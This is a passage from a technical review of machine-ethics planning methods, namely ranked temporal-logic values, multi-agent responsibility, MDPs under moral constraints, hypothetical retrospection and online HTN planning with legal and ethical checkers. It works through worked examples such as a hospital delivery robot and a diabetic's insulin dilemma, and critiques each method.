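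One of these is causation. Sarmiento, Bourgne and colleagues (2022) argue that a planner which refers to ethical norms must deal with causation, although much work in computational ethics leaves it in the background or ignores it. For example, a rule might add the feature *harm* if a patient is injured when the plan ends. The rule applies whether the robot injured the patient or the patient slipped in another room. If the injury was unavoidable, the extra cost is the same for every plan and does not affect the choice between them. But the record will still list a harm, and a user might conclude that the robot was responsible. The modeller can attach the rule to an action instead, as with dishonesty, but must then know in advance which actions cause injuries and in what circumstances.

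The difference between means and side effects raises a similar problem. A rule about deaths in the final state gives the same result whether a bystander diverts the trolley or pushes the man off the footbridge. A second rule could add the feature *using a person as a means* whenever the plan contains `push`, and the planner would then treat the cases differently, but only because the modeller had already classified pushing that way. Lindner and colleagues' test for means needs no such label, but it has to run the plan again with the death deleted, and a soft goal has no equivalent of this second run. A program could apply the test to finished plans and add the feature afterwards, but that would be too late to guide the search.

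Probabilities are missing too, though a modeller might try to include risk by multiplying a violation's weight by its probability. With the weights 1, 4 and 12, a 10% risk of the gravest violation would then have a weight of 1.2, less than the 4 for a certain violation of rank 2. That may be a sensible trade-off, but the ranking is no longer strict. Using the full 12 for any risk preserves the strict ranking but, as in Ethan, makes a tiny risk count as much as a certainty.

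## Values written as ordered conditions over time, 2022 to 2023

The ethical rules of Jedwabny and colleagues apply at a single moment, either when the agent performs a particular action or when the plan ends. But many moral requirements concern the order of events. For example, a robot that injures someone should fetch help afterwards. In 2022, Grandi and colleagues proposed a planning framework that treats every value as a condition on the whole course of a plan and ranks these conditions by importance. They write the conditions in linear temporal logic, which computer scientists have used since the 1970s to specify how a program should behave over time.

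### Conditions on a sequence of states

A plan produces a sequence of states, beginning with the initial one. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has four operators for describing such a sequence:

- Xφ ("next") is true if φ holds in the next state.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every point before then.
- Fφ ("eventually") is true if φ holds now or at some later point.
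- Gφ ("always") is true if φ holds now and at every later point.

The last two are abbreviations: Fφ stands for "true U φ", and Gφ for ¬F¬φ. (The papers print Gφ as ¬(true U φ), which would mean that φ never holds, but their examples use it in the sense given here.)

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never lie | G ¬lied |
| If someone is hurt, help arrives later | G (hurt → F helped) |
| In cold weather, close an outside door immediately after opening it | G ((cold ∧ door_open) → X ¬door_open) |
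| Do not operate before the patient consents | ¬operating U consent |

PDDL3 can express the first two, but it has no operator for "next". The formula about the door also rules out a plan that ends on a cold day with the door open, because the last state has no next state in which the door could be closed. In the formula about consent, "until" requires consent to come at some point, so if the patient never consents, the robot violates the formula even if it never operates. To allow this case, the modeller has to add "or G ¬operating".

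These formulas detect harm that is not recorded in the final state, without an extra fact such as "someone has been injured". If a robot knocks a man over and then helps him up, the plan violates G ¬hurt but satisfies G (hurt → F helped). If the robot drives on and the man gets up by himself, the plan violates both formulas.

### Comparing plans level by level

Grandi and colleagues sort an agent's values into levels Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ωₘ, each a set of formulas. Level 1 is the most important, the reverse of Ethan's numbering. To compare two plans, a program works out which formulas of level 1 each plan satisfies. If the two sets are identical, it goes on to level 2, and so on. At the first level k where the sets differ, plan π₂ is better than plan π₁ if

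Sat(Ωₖ, π₁) ⊂ Sat(Ωₖ, π₂),

where ⊂ means that the second set contains all of the first and more. If neither set contains the other, neither plan is better, as with the care robot outside the bathroom, and the program ignores all the lower levels. A second, quantitative version counts the satisfied formulas at each level, much as Ethan counts violations.

The two versions can rank plans differently. Suppose safety and privacy are both at level 1 and politeness is at level 2. One plan protects only safety, while the other protects privacy and is polite. The first version does not rank these plans. In the quantitative version, they tie at level 1, so the polite plan ranks higher. Grandi and colleagues take the idea of using lower-priority values only as tie-breakers from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who wrote about choosing when a conflict of values remains unresolved.

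Grandi and colleagues treat the agent's goals, which they also call desires, as one more set of formulas in the ranking rather than as hard constraints. A number μ, the agent's morality level, sets where the desires rank. The desires become level μ, and the values from that level onwards each move down one. With m levels of values, μ ranges from 1, which puts the desires first, to m + 1, which puts them last.

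Their example is the hospital robot with the air horn. A person is blocking its way as it delivers blood, and it can either ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound the horn. If the operating theatre is far away, the horn is only annoying, and the two plans produce these states:

```
ask, move:    {blocked} → {delayed} → {delayed, destination}
horn, move:   {blocked} → {annoyed} → {annoyed, destination}
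```

The robot has two levels of values and two desires:

| Condition | Formula | Ask, then move | Horn, then move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, level 1 | G ¬dangerous | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Value, level 2 | G ¬annoyed | Satisfied | Violated |
| Desire | F destination | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Desire | F (destination ∧ ¬delayed) | Violated | Satisfied |

At morality level 3, the desires rank below both values. The two plans are equal on danger, but sounding the horn is more annoying, so the robot asks instead. At morality level 2, the desires rank between danger and annoyance. Sounding the horn satisfies both desires and asking satisfies only one, so the robot sounds the horn. Near the operating theatre, the horn violates the danger value, so the robot asks at both levels. At morality level 1, where the desires rank first, it would sound the horn even there, so Grandi and colleagues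 would restrict this robot to levels 2 and 3.

Because the delivery is no longer a hard goal, the robot may never complete it. If the person ignores the request, standing still forever is better at morality level 3 than sounding the horn, because it annoys nobody. A classical planner with the delivery as its goal would sound the horn.

The term "morality level" fits the example poorly. Grandi and colleagues suggest lowering the level for an urgent delivery to an ongoing operation, but a patient's need for blood is a moral reason to hurry. A modeller could instead keep the ranking fixed and insert a value between the other two:

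urgent → F (destination ∧ ¬delayed)

Both plans satisfy this automatically on a routine trip, but only the horn plan satisfies it on an urgent one. The choices are the same as before, and the values include the reason for using the horn. A morality level is easier to adjust because it is a single number, but someone has to decide when to adjust it.

### The cost of finding a best plan

Comparing two given plans takes polynomial time. The program runs each plan once, evaluates every formula on the resulting states and compares the results level by level, starting at the top. Determining whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even with a limit on the plan's length. It is also PSPACE-complete to determine whether the agent could satisfy one more value without giving up any it already satisfies.

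Ordinary planning is also PSPACE-complete, so ranked values and conditions over time do not make this already hard problem harder in this sense. To show that polynomial memory is enough, Grandi and colleagues describe a program that goes through every possible plan and compares each with the one in question. The blood robot has four actions, counting doing nothing, so it has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible plans of 20 steps. A practical planner would search more efficiently, but Grandi and colleagues accept that a robot may often be unable to guarantee a plan that no other beats, and they call for approximate methods. A robot could still generate a few candidates and rank them quickly, which is roughly how Ethan works.

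The ranking also makes it easy to explain why one plan beat another, because the robot can name the values at the highest level where the two differ. For example, it can say that it did not use the horn because that would have annoyed someone. Such an explanation covers one particular alternative and doesn't show that the robot considered all of them.

### When other agents also act

Grandi, Lorini and Parker (2023), in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, extended the framework to several agents who share one ranked set of values. They also let formulas refer directly to actions, so a modeller no longer needs a fact such as `lied` to forbid lying. In their main example, a childcare robot, Rob, shares toys between two children, Adam and Beth. Level 1 contains two subsistence values, one requiring that Adam end up with at least one toy and the other requiring the same for Beth. Level 2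 is property, which forbids taking a toy from anyone else but allows giving away one's own. Level 3 is equality, which requires the children to end up with the same number of toys.

A central planner can write a joint plan, which fixes everyone's actions. This plan produces a single sequence of states, so the comparison works as before. If Rob has two toys, it gives one to each child and satisfies all the values. If Rob has only one toy, the best plan is to give that toy to either child, which satisfies property and one of the subsistence values.

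Without a central planner, Rob knows only its own plan, and the outcome also depends on what the children do. Grandi and colleagues consider several ways to judge such a plan. An optimistic agent compares its plans by their best possible outcomes, and a pessimistic agent compares them by their worst. The other criteria concern responsibility. An agent is *passively* blameworthy for breaking a value if, given what the others did, it could have prevented the violation. It is *actively* blameworthy if its plan guarantees the violation whatever the others do, unless the violation was inevitable. Praise for upholding a value works the same way.

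Suppose several agents want a bin emptied, and each can either empty it or do nothing:

- The optimistic agent has no preference, because even if it does nothing, someone else might empty the bin.
- The pessimistic agent empties it, because otherwise perhaps nobody will.
- The agent concerned with responsibility also empties it. Doing nothing risks passive blame, while emptying the bin earns both kinds of praise.

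Pessimism gives no guidance in the toy example. Adam could block every move Rob makes by grabbing at the same toy, while Beth does whatever else violates the most values, so the worst outcome is equally bad whatever Rob does. Optimism rules out taking a toy from a child, because that violates the property value even in the best case. Responsibility leads to the same choice without assuming that the children behave well. If Adam grabs a toy, that violates the property value, but Rob could not have prevented it and is not to blame.

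Even an optimistic or pessimistic comparison of two individual plans is PSPACE-complete, because the program has to consider what all the other agents might do. Checking whether a plan risks blame for a single value is just as hard. The 2023 paper does not combine the blame for several values into a ranking of plans.

Parker (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection*, shows that comparing plans by the values for which each might bring blame can favour a plan that is worse whatever other agents do. The method lists these values for each plan and prefers the plan with the less serious list. Suppose one plan always violates exactly one of three values, but which one depends on another agent. A second plan always violates the two most important. The first plan is better in every case, but the method prefers the second because the first plan's list includes all three values.

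Parker's alternative is to minimise regret, the gap between the actual outcome and the best one the agent could have reached given what the others did. He tested it in a simulation with two agents, each of which had four actions with random effects, and ran every pairing 100,000 times. The scores below are average utilities when both agents weighted the values identically:

| Method | Partner uses the same method | Partner acts at random |
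|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 33.2 | 9.0 |
| Pessimistic | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Regret-minimising (the better of two versions) | 21.9 | 13.7 |

Optimism helped only when the partner was also trying to do well. A central planner that chose both agents' actions averaged 48.5, far more than any pair of agents without one. The simulated plans had only one action, and the values were weighted numbers with no moral content, so the scores cannot show how a robot would fare among people.

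Judging an agent by regret alone can be harsh if it chose sensibly but was unlucky. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, therefore allow excuses. An agent has an excuse for not choosing an alternative if its own choice would have turned out better than that alternative had the other agents acted differently. They prove that an agent can always excuse a bad result if and only if no alternative to its choice is at least as good in every case and better in some. At least one such choice also minimises regret, so an agent can always achieve both aims together.

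An agent can cause harm without deserving blame. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) describe an autonomous vehicle at a junction that does not know whether a second vehicle has already crossed. If both drive at the same moment, they collide, and each is passively responsible because it could have waited. A stronger kind of responsibility also requires the agent to know that its actions could or would lead to the outcome. They consider even this stronger kind necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. The criterion can also make agents too cautious, because if neither vehicle will risk responsibility for a collision, both wait and neither crosses.

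### Objections to ranked formulas

Under a strict ranking, satisfying one more formula at level 1 outweighs any loss at lower levels. Suppose level 1 forbids a hospital robot to touch visitors and level 2 requires it to deliver medication. The robot would let five patients miss their doses to avoid brushing against a visitor's sleeve. Grandi and colleagues chose strict priority over weights so that lesser values such as politeness, however many were combined, could never override safety. Their reason is convincing if level 1 contains only grave matters, so the modeller should forbid knocking people over at that level and put light contact at a lower one. Putting touch and medication on the same level would let the quantitative version weigh five missed doses against one touch. But if the touch rule covered both brushing against a visitor and knocking one over, that version would count each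 as one violation.

A plan also either satisfies a formula or doesn't, with no degrees in between. Grandi and colleagues mention reducing greenhouse gas emissions as one value, and a plan that cuts emissions by 1% satisfies it as fully as one that halves them. They acknowledge that their framework is less suited to values of this kind. A modeller can add formulas for cuts of 10%, 20% and so on, and use the quantitative version to count how many a plan satisfies.

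For rules that a condition φ should always hold, *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) gives partial credit to a system that satisfies "always eventually φ", meaning that φ holds again and again. This helps with systems that run indefinitely, but not much with plans that end. In a finite sequence, "always eventually φ" is true exactly when φ holds in the last state, so a robot that blocked a fire exit until the end of its work and then cleared it would get the same credit as one that blocked it for a moment.

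A further objection is that the framework needs a ranking of values but does not supply one. Grandi and colleagues leave open whether people should impose the values or agents should learn them, and whether those values should be about consequences or duties. They intend the framework to accommodate many moral views, though they think it most naturally fits pluralistic consequentialism, in which an agent judges outcomes by several distinct values. The framework therefore cannot settle a disagreement about priorities. In the toy example, if equality and subsistence swap ranks and there is only one toy, the best plan is for Rob to keep it, because the children are equal when neither has anything.

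Writing a value as a formula also involves moral choices. The equality value in the toy example is written as "eventually always equal", which in a finite plan means equal in the last state. Adam could therefore keep both toys all afternoon, as long as Beth has one at the end. If the formula were "always equal", Rob would violate it by handing out the toys one at a time, because the first child would have a toy before the second. The modeller has to decide how long one child may wait before the sharing counts as unequal.

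## Planning with uncertain outcomes and disputed moral theories, 2021 to 2025

In nearly all the planning tasks so far, an action has exactly the effects listed for it. Grandi and colleagues allowed for interference by other agents, but their childcare robot considered only what the children might do, not how likely they were to do it. A robot that drives or looks after patients often has to choose between a small chance of serious harm and a large chance of lesser harm.

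Planners usually represent such choices as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, and a reward for each transition. Since the agent doesn't know which state will come next, it needs a policy rather than a fixed sequence of actions. A policy specifies an action for every state the agent might reach and, if time is limited, for every time step.

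In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker and colleagues use a dilemma from Jules Coleman's work on the philosophy of law. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but Hal does not have permission to enter her house and take it. A delivery will arrive in two hours. If Hal waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so he dies with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If he steals the insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

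Suppose each death has a utility of −10. The expected utility of a policy is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

waiting: 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4
stealing: 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5

Standard MDP algorithms look for the policy with the highest expected total reward. One method works backwards from the end, using

V(s, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′, t + 1)],

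where V(s, t) is the best expected total from state s at time t, P is the probability of moving to state s′, R is the reward for doing so, and the sum runs over all s′. With one hour left, waiting is worth −6 and stealing −5, so Hal should steal. With two hours left, waiting for an hour and then stealing is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8, so he should steal at once.

### Objections to expected utility

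Using this calculation as an ethical rule is controversial. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that numerical rewards for outcomes fit naturally with consequentialism. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) argues that whether a policy is morally good has little to do with whether it maximises expected reward, unless the reward itself is moral.

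Even people who judge by consequences may object to averaging outcomes by probability. Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, notes that averaging treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people the same as the certain death of one person, so it does not allow special caution about catastrophes. It also ignores who bears the risk, who benefits and whether anyone consented. People rarely defend the calculation after an accident. A company whose plant has exploded usually admits that it should have done more or blames someone else, and seldom says that the explosion was an acceptable part of maximising total utility.

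Hansson still accepts expected utility for some decisions. If compulsory seat belts would reduce a country's road deaths from 400 a year to 300, and the aim is to reduce deaths, the averages are a good guide because chance evens out over many accidents. This argument does not apply to a single rare decision like Hal's.

Expected utility also requires a common scale for all values, which may not exist. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, point out that a holiday in Hawaii is clearly worth more than an apple, but how much more is uncertain. Absolute rules are difficult to apply under risk for a different reason. A rule against any chance of causing harm would forbid almost everything, so a modeller needs to set a threshold for the probability of harm. If that threshold rises with the expected benefit, the rule starts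 to turn into utilitarianism.

### Maximising reward under a moral constraint

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically compliant sequential decision making*, keep the reward for the task but separate it from ethics. Their "ethically compliant autonomous system" has an MDP for the task and a moral principle ρ, which classifies every policy as moral or immoral. The planner then solves

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π),

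where V(π) is the expected task reward of policy π. A developer could instead subtract penalties from the reward, but this would again put the task and the ethics on one scale, and small changes to the reward can cause large and unexpected changes in behaviour.

One of their principles is based on Ross's *prima facie* duties. The developer lists the duties neglected in each state and assigns a penalty to each neglect. A policy is moral if its expected total penalty is no higher than a tolerance τ. The planner can find such a policy by linear programming, which optimises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The unknowns are how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state.

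Svegliato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated self-driving car in a small city. Pedestrian traffic on each road was light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2, and the car could drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it. The table gives the "price of morality", which is the task value the car lost relative to the best policy with no ethical constraint, on three trips.

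| Moral principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never drive above the limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Also never drive at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Copy cautious drivers | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
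| Also copy drivers who avoid highways and student areas | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The last two rows show the encoding of virtue ethics, which lets the car take an action in a state only if an exemplary driver took that action in that state. Copying the cautious drivers has exactly the same cost as following the stricter speed rule, because both lead the car to drive at the limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic. The encoding therefore represents only virtuous drivers' actions, not their character.

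The duties version limits only the expected total of neglect, so the car can neglect its duties more on some roads than on others. With a tolerance of 9, it used the tolerance on the first road, where it sometimes drove above the speed limit in light traffic and drove at the limit in heavy traffic. It was more careful on the remaining roads. For the same reason, the best policy may involve chance. If theft has a penalty of 1 in Hal's case and the tolerance is 0.5, the best policy that complies is for Hal to toss a coin and steal if it lands heads.

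In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics tried to enforce the same driving rules by specifying duties and by changing the rewards directly. Every policy made by specifying duties was as fast as the rules allowed and stayed within the permitted number of violations, while most of those made by changing the rewards were too slow or broke the rules. Specifying duties also took less time, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45. The sample is small, but the result supports the argument for separating the ethics from the task.

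### When no policy qualifies

Svegliato and colleagues call a system "unrealizable" when every policy violates the moral principle. They recommend that its developers reconsider the system's moral implications and adjust the model if that is safe.

*Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) includes an example in which two lanes of traffic merge into one, and a car with the right of way can continue or let another car in. The paper's version of the Golden Rule forbids any action that lowers another driver's expected value by more than a tolerance. When the researchers added a risk of accidents, no policy satisfied the rule at any tolerance below 0.5. At 0.5 and above, the car always continued, as it would with no ethical constraint.

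Nashed and colleagues' utilitarian principle always allows some policy, since at least one action must have the highest total value. Their Golden Rule principle can rule out every policy, which they consider an advantage because developers then have to ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution. Such a failure is a good reason to stop before a car goes on sale, but it doesn't help a car that is already in the merging lane and must act. Kolker and colleagues designed their method to return a policy even when every option is objectionable.

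### Looking back from each outcome

Their method builds on Hansson's hypothetical retrospection. Before making a decision, the agent considers each possible outcome and checks whether the decision would still be defensible in hindsight, given the agent's values and the information available when it decided.

This differs from minimising regret, which can count against a sensible choice that turned out badly. Hansson describes a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm that never goes off. The owner can defend the purchase by citing fires that might have happened. The agent should search for the outcomes in which each option would be hardest to defend.

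If some option is defensible from every outcome, the agent should choose one like that. Otherwise it faces a moral dilemma, and Hansson recommends the option whose worst violation is least serious. Let f(a, v) be how seriously option a violates moral requirements when judged from viewpoint v. The agent chooses the option a with the smallest value of

maxᵥ f(a, v).

The retrospective judgement f can take probabilities into account, but the rule does not average over outcomes.

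### Several theories at once

In 2023, Kolker and colleagues turned this procedure into a program for choosing single actions. The 2025 paper extends it to policies, using what they call a multi-moral Markov decision process. This has a set of moral theories, a set of moral considerations and a ranking of the theories in place of a single reward function.

A moral consideration consists of a kind of morally relevant information and the rules for extracting it from each transition, combining it with probabilities and comparing the results. For utility, the information is a number, and the program computes an expected value. For an absolute ban on stealing, the information is whether a theft occurs, and a policy violates the ban if it has any chance of leading to a theft.

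A moral theory uses one or more considerations to compare policies and their outcomes. Stakeholders such as owners and regulators choose the theories and can rank them in a lexicographic order, as in Ethan and the work of Grandi and colleagues. Stakeholders can also give two theories the same rank if they have no preference or are unsure which is right.

For every possible outcome of every policy, the program creates an argument that the policy was the right choice. An argument for policy π, based on outcome h, attacks an argument for policy π′, based on outcome h′, if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

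1. Is h better than h′ according to the theory?
2. Was π expected to do better than π′ according to the theory?

The second question prevents criticism based only on bad luck. If Hal steals the insulin and still dies, utilitarianism gives no grounds for an attack, because stealing had the higher expected utility. A higher-ranked theory can also block an attack if π′ had a better expected outcome than π under that theory.

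The non-acceptability of a policy is the probability that it leads to an outcome whose argument is attacked. The program chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability. If that lowest value is above zero, the situation is a moral dilemma.

This procedure can differ from maximising expected utility only when it includes a theory other than utilitarianism. With utilitarianism alone, no other policy can attack the one with the highest expected utility, because the answer to the second question is always no. Every policy with a lower expected utility has an outcome worse than some outcome of the best policy, so it is always attacked. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths therefore counts the same as one certain death, and Hansson's objection still applies.

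### Waiting or stealing

Kolker and colleagues apply two theories of equal rank to Hal's case, utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing:

| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Utility | Ground for attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.16 | 0 | None |
| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | −10 | Utility |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | −10 | Utility |
| Steal | Both live | 0.60 | 0 | Theft |
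| Steal | Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | Theft |
| Steal | Only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 | Theft |
| Steal | Both die | 0.10 | −20 | Theft |

If Hal waits and dies, stealing could have led to a better outcome and was expected to, so the argument for waiting is attacked. If Hal waits and lives, no outcome is better. Waiting therefore has a non-acceptability of 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84. Every outcome of stealing includes a theft that waiting would have avoided, so stealing has a non-acceptability of 1.0. The method selects waiting, although stealing has the higher expected utility.

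These figures count each outcome once. The formula printed in the paper multiplies each probability by the number of attacks, which would raise the figure for stealing to 3.0, since all three outcomes of waiting attack each theft. Waiting is the better choice under either method, but with the printed formula a modeller could make stealing look worse just by splitting waiting into more outcomes.

Ranking the theories removes the dilemma. Placing utilitarianism higher blocks the attacks based on theft and reduces the non-acceptability of stealing to zero, so Hal steals. Placing the ban higher blocks the attacks based on utility, so Hal waits.

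### A planner for small problems

The first stage of the planning algorithm uses a heuristic search to find the undominated policies, exploring only states that might still be part of one. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one. The second stage generates the arguments for the undominated policies and compares them.

The planner can also pursue ordinary goals at limited cost. Kolker and colleagues give the example of an investment system that donates to charity until its owner is bankrupt. To prevent this, their planner discards policies whose expected cost exceeds a budget, chooses the least objectionable of the rest, and breaks ties by cost. Svegliato and colleagues instead set a moral limit first and then optimize task performance within it.

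Kolker and colleagues made the insulin case more detailed for their experiments. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and each step takes ten minutes. Without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step and Carla a 10% chance. Hal may be caught on the way, has to search the house, and can leave money for Carla. Separate theories represent Hal's well-being and Carla's.

| Theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability | Running time |
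|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 | 44.5 ms |
| Carla above Hal | Wait | 0 | 44.7 ms |
| Hal above Carla | Steal | 0 | 44.0 ms |
| Hal, Carla and the ban on stealing equal | Steal | 0.237 | 59.2 ms |

The 0.109 in the first row must come from attacks based on Carla's theory, in outcomes that are worse for her. Hal's theory cannot justify an attack on the chosen policy, because that policy is already the best available for him. Kolker and colleagues instead suggest that the 0.109 comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway, which their definitions don't support.

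The running times, measured on an ordinary laptop, are short because the problem has only 286 combinations of state and time. The search still had to expand between 243 and 271 of them. The number of possible outcomes of a policy can grow exponentially with its length, and the program compares the outcomes of different policies. Kolker and colleagues therefore recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. They may later try planning only a few steps ahead or sampling the outcomes. Sampling would save time, but it could miss rare disasters, which are often the outcomes where a decision is hardest to defend.

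### Is waiting the right answer?

In the two-hour version, the method has Hal accept an 84% chance of death to avoid a theft. One defence is that the stakeholders chose this by ranking the two theories equally. If they think saving lives matters more than property, they can rank utilitarianism higher, and Hal will steal.

Equal rank works almost like a veto here, even though it is meant to express uncertainty about which theory is right. Stealing is certain to break the ban, so its non-acceptability is 1.0, and Hal must wait unless waiting is also certain to come under attack. He would have to wait even if he had a 99% chance of dying while he did so.

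The same thing happens in the 2023 paper, where an automated library can recommend a useful book to a student only by misusing other students' data. The recommendation would raise the student's chance of passing a test from 30% to 54%. When Kolker and colleagues combine the value of passing with a ban on misusing data, every outcome of recommending the book comes under attack. The library therefore makes no recommendation, even though that choice comes under attack in the 70% of cases where the student fails. They acknowledge that combining incompatible theories can lead to "worst of both worlds" solutions.

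The longer insulin experiment has the opposite result, for an equally odd reason. Hal chooses to steal even when the ban on stealing has equal rank. He has to reach the house and search it first, and he will probably die before he can take anything, so the plan has a fairly low probability of theft. The ban therefore counts for less when Hal is less likely to reach the insulin alive.

Both verdicts come from measuring how often a choice would be open to criticism, not how serious the criticism would be. A theft after which everyone lives counts as much as an avoidable death. Hansson's rule for dilemmas instead compares the worst violations, which here are Hal's death after waiting and Carla's death after the theft. It might still favour waiting, because Hansson holds that people have a right, though not an absolute one, not to be exposed to risks by others, and stealing exposes Carla to a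 25% risk of death without her consent.

That would be a good reason for Hal to wait, but the method selects waiting for a different reason. If Carla had plenty of insulin and a single dose were certain to save Hal, stealing it would put nobody at risk. Stealing would still have a non-acceptability of 1.0, compared with 0.84 for waiting, so the method would still select waiting.

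## Applying norms while a plan is being carried out, 2022 to 2026

Most of the planners described so far apply their norms before the agent starts to act. But a user may withdraw consent after a program has copied their data, or a storm may close airspace that was open at take-off. A plan that was permissible at the start can become impermissible while the agent is carrying it out, so the agent has to apply its norms again during execution.

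An agent cannot rely on its user to notice a change while a plan is being carried out. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) cites experiments in which people controlling several unmanned aircraft at once often failed to reroute them around airspace that had unexpectedly become restricted, partly because they were busy with other tasks.

### Planning by breaking down tasks

Several of the systems that handle such changes use HTN planning. Instead of a goal, an HTN planner receives a task and a set of methods, each of which splits a task into smaller ones under certain conditions. It keeps splitting until only actions are left. Two methods are enough for moving data across a network:

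```
move(Data, From, To)
   if From = To:                       nothing to do
   if a line connects From to Next:    transfer(Data, From, Next),

move(Data, Next, To)
```

The second method contains a smaller version of its own task, so the planner applies it repeatedly until the data arrive. If several lines leave a server, each leads to a different plan. According to *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014), if the subtasks come in a fixed order, as they do here, a program can always determine whether a plan exists.

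When something goes wrong during execution, the agent can plan again from scratch or repair its existing plan. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which repair was faster and changed less of the plan. It also shows that repair algorithms differ in which plans they allow as repairs. Suppose a method splits a task into actions a, b and c, and c turns out to be impossible after the agent has done a and b. Two of the paper's three algorithms may restart the task with another method, so that the agent does a, b, a′, b′, c′. The third, Rewrite, rejects this sequence because no method generates it. The difference could matter morally if, for example, a and a′ each give a patient a painkiller, because restarting the task would then give the patient two doses.

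### Laws as preconditions, ethics as costs

*Towards Legally and Ethically Correct Online HTN Planning for Data Transfer* (Hayashi and Satoh, 2022) proposes a planner that updates its plan during execution. Legal norms are written as preconditions of actions, which makes them hard constraints. Ethical norms are written as extra costs because many planners do not support soft preconditions.

The planner keeps alternative plans, together with the preconditions that might change. If a precondition becomes false, it discards the plans that depend on it and switches to the remaining plan with the lowest cost. It also stores plans that are currently impossible, and restores them if their preconditions become true. Hayashi and Satoh added a step that re-sorts the plans whenever a cost changes.

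Their example, which they repeated in 2023, has seven servers. Server 2 holds data on people's habits, server 4 can analyse that data for marketing, and the result has to reach server 5. Servers 1 and 6 are in country X, and the rest are in country Y. Company B owns servers 6 and 7, and company A owns the others. Every action costs 1, except that transfers between servers 2 and 3 and between servers 3 and 5 cost 2 because those lines are slow.

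| Stage | New information | Remaining plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Retrieve, 2→1→4, analyse, 4→7→5 | 6 |
| After retrieval | The data may not legally enter country X | 2→3→4, analyse, 4→7→5 | 6 |
| After analysis | Sending the result to company B is unethical | 4→3→5 | 3 |

At the last stage in Hayashi and Satoh's *Online HTN Planning for Data Transfer and Utilization*, the planner raises the cost of the transfer from server 4 to server 7, previously 1, to 10. The route through server 7 now has a total cost of 11, more than the route through server 3. Each round of planning takes between 3 and 6 milliseconds on average. The test used no real checkers, so it shows how the planner responds to a verdict but not how a program would reach one.

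The penalty applies to a single line, although the objection is to company B. Suppose server 3 also fails after the analysis. The direct route through server 7 has a cost of 11, but 4→1→6→7→5 has a cost of only 4, so the planner would choose the longer route and send the result to two of company B's servers instead of one. An ethical checker could flag the problem once the result reached server 1, but by then the result would have gone abroad unnecessarily. This can happen because the checker examines only the agent's next action, shortly before the agent performs it.

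Hayashi and Satoh describe the use of costs as utilitarian, but the 10 doesn't measure anyone's welfare.

### Separate legal and ethical checkers

A larger group, Hayashi, Mitsikas and colleagues (2023), then built the legal and ethical checkers in *Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance*. They separated the checkers from the planner because law, ethics and planning require different specialists. The planner sends its lowest-cost plan to the legal checker, then the next lowest, and so on until it has enough legal plans. The ethical checker selects the best of these, and the planner repeats the process if circumstances change.

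In their example, a company uses personal data to recommend jobs. There are 16 possible plans, and the legal checker rejects the eight that use data without the user's permission. Each of six ethical norms then produces a ranking of the remaining eight, which counts as a vote. One plan beats another if it ranks higher under more of the norms, and the plan with the best record in these comparisons wins. The winning plan sends everything through a server inside the EU, although a server outside the EU is less busy.

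Two of the six norms, avoiding transfers out of the EU and avoiding less secure servers, rank the plans identically because the server outside the EU is also the less secure one. Together they outweigh the norm that favours less busy servers. If the modeller removed either of the two, four plans would tie for first place. The outcome therefore depends on whether the modeller includes one norm against that server or two.

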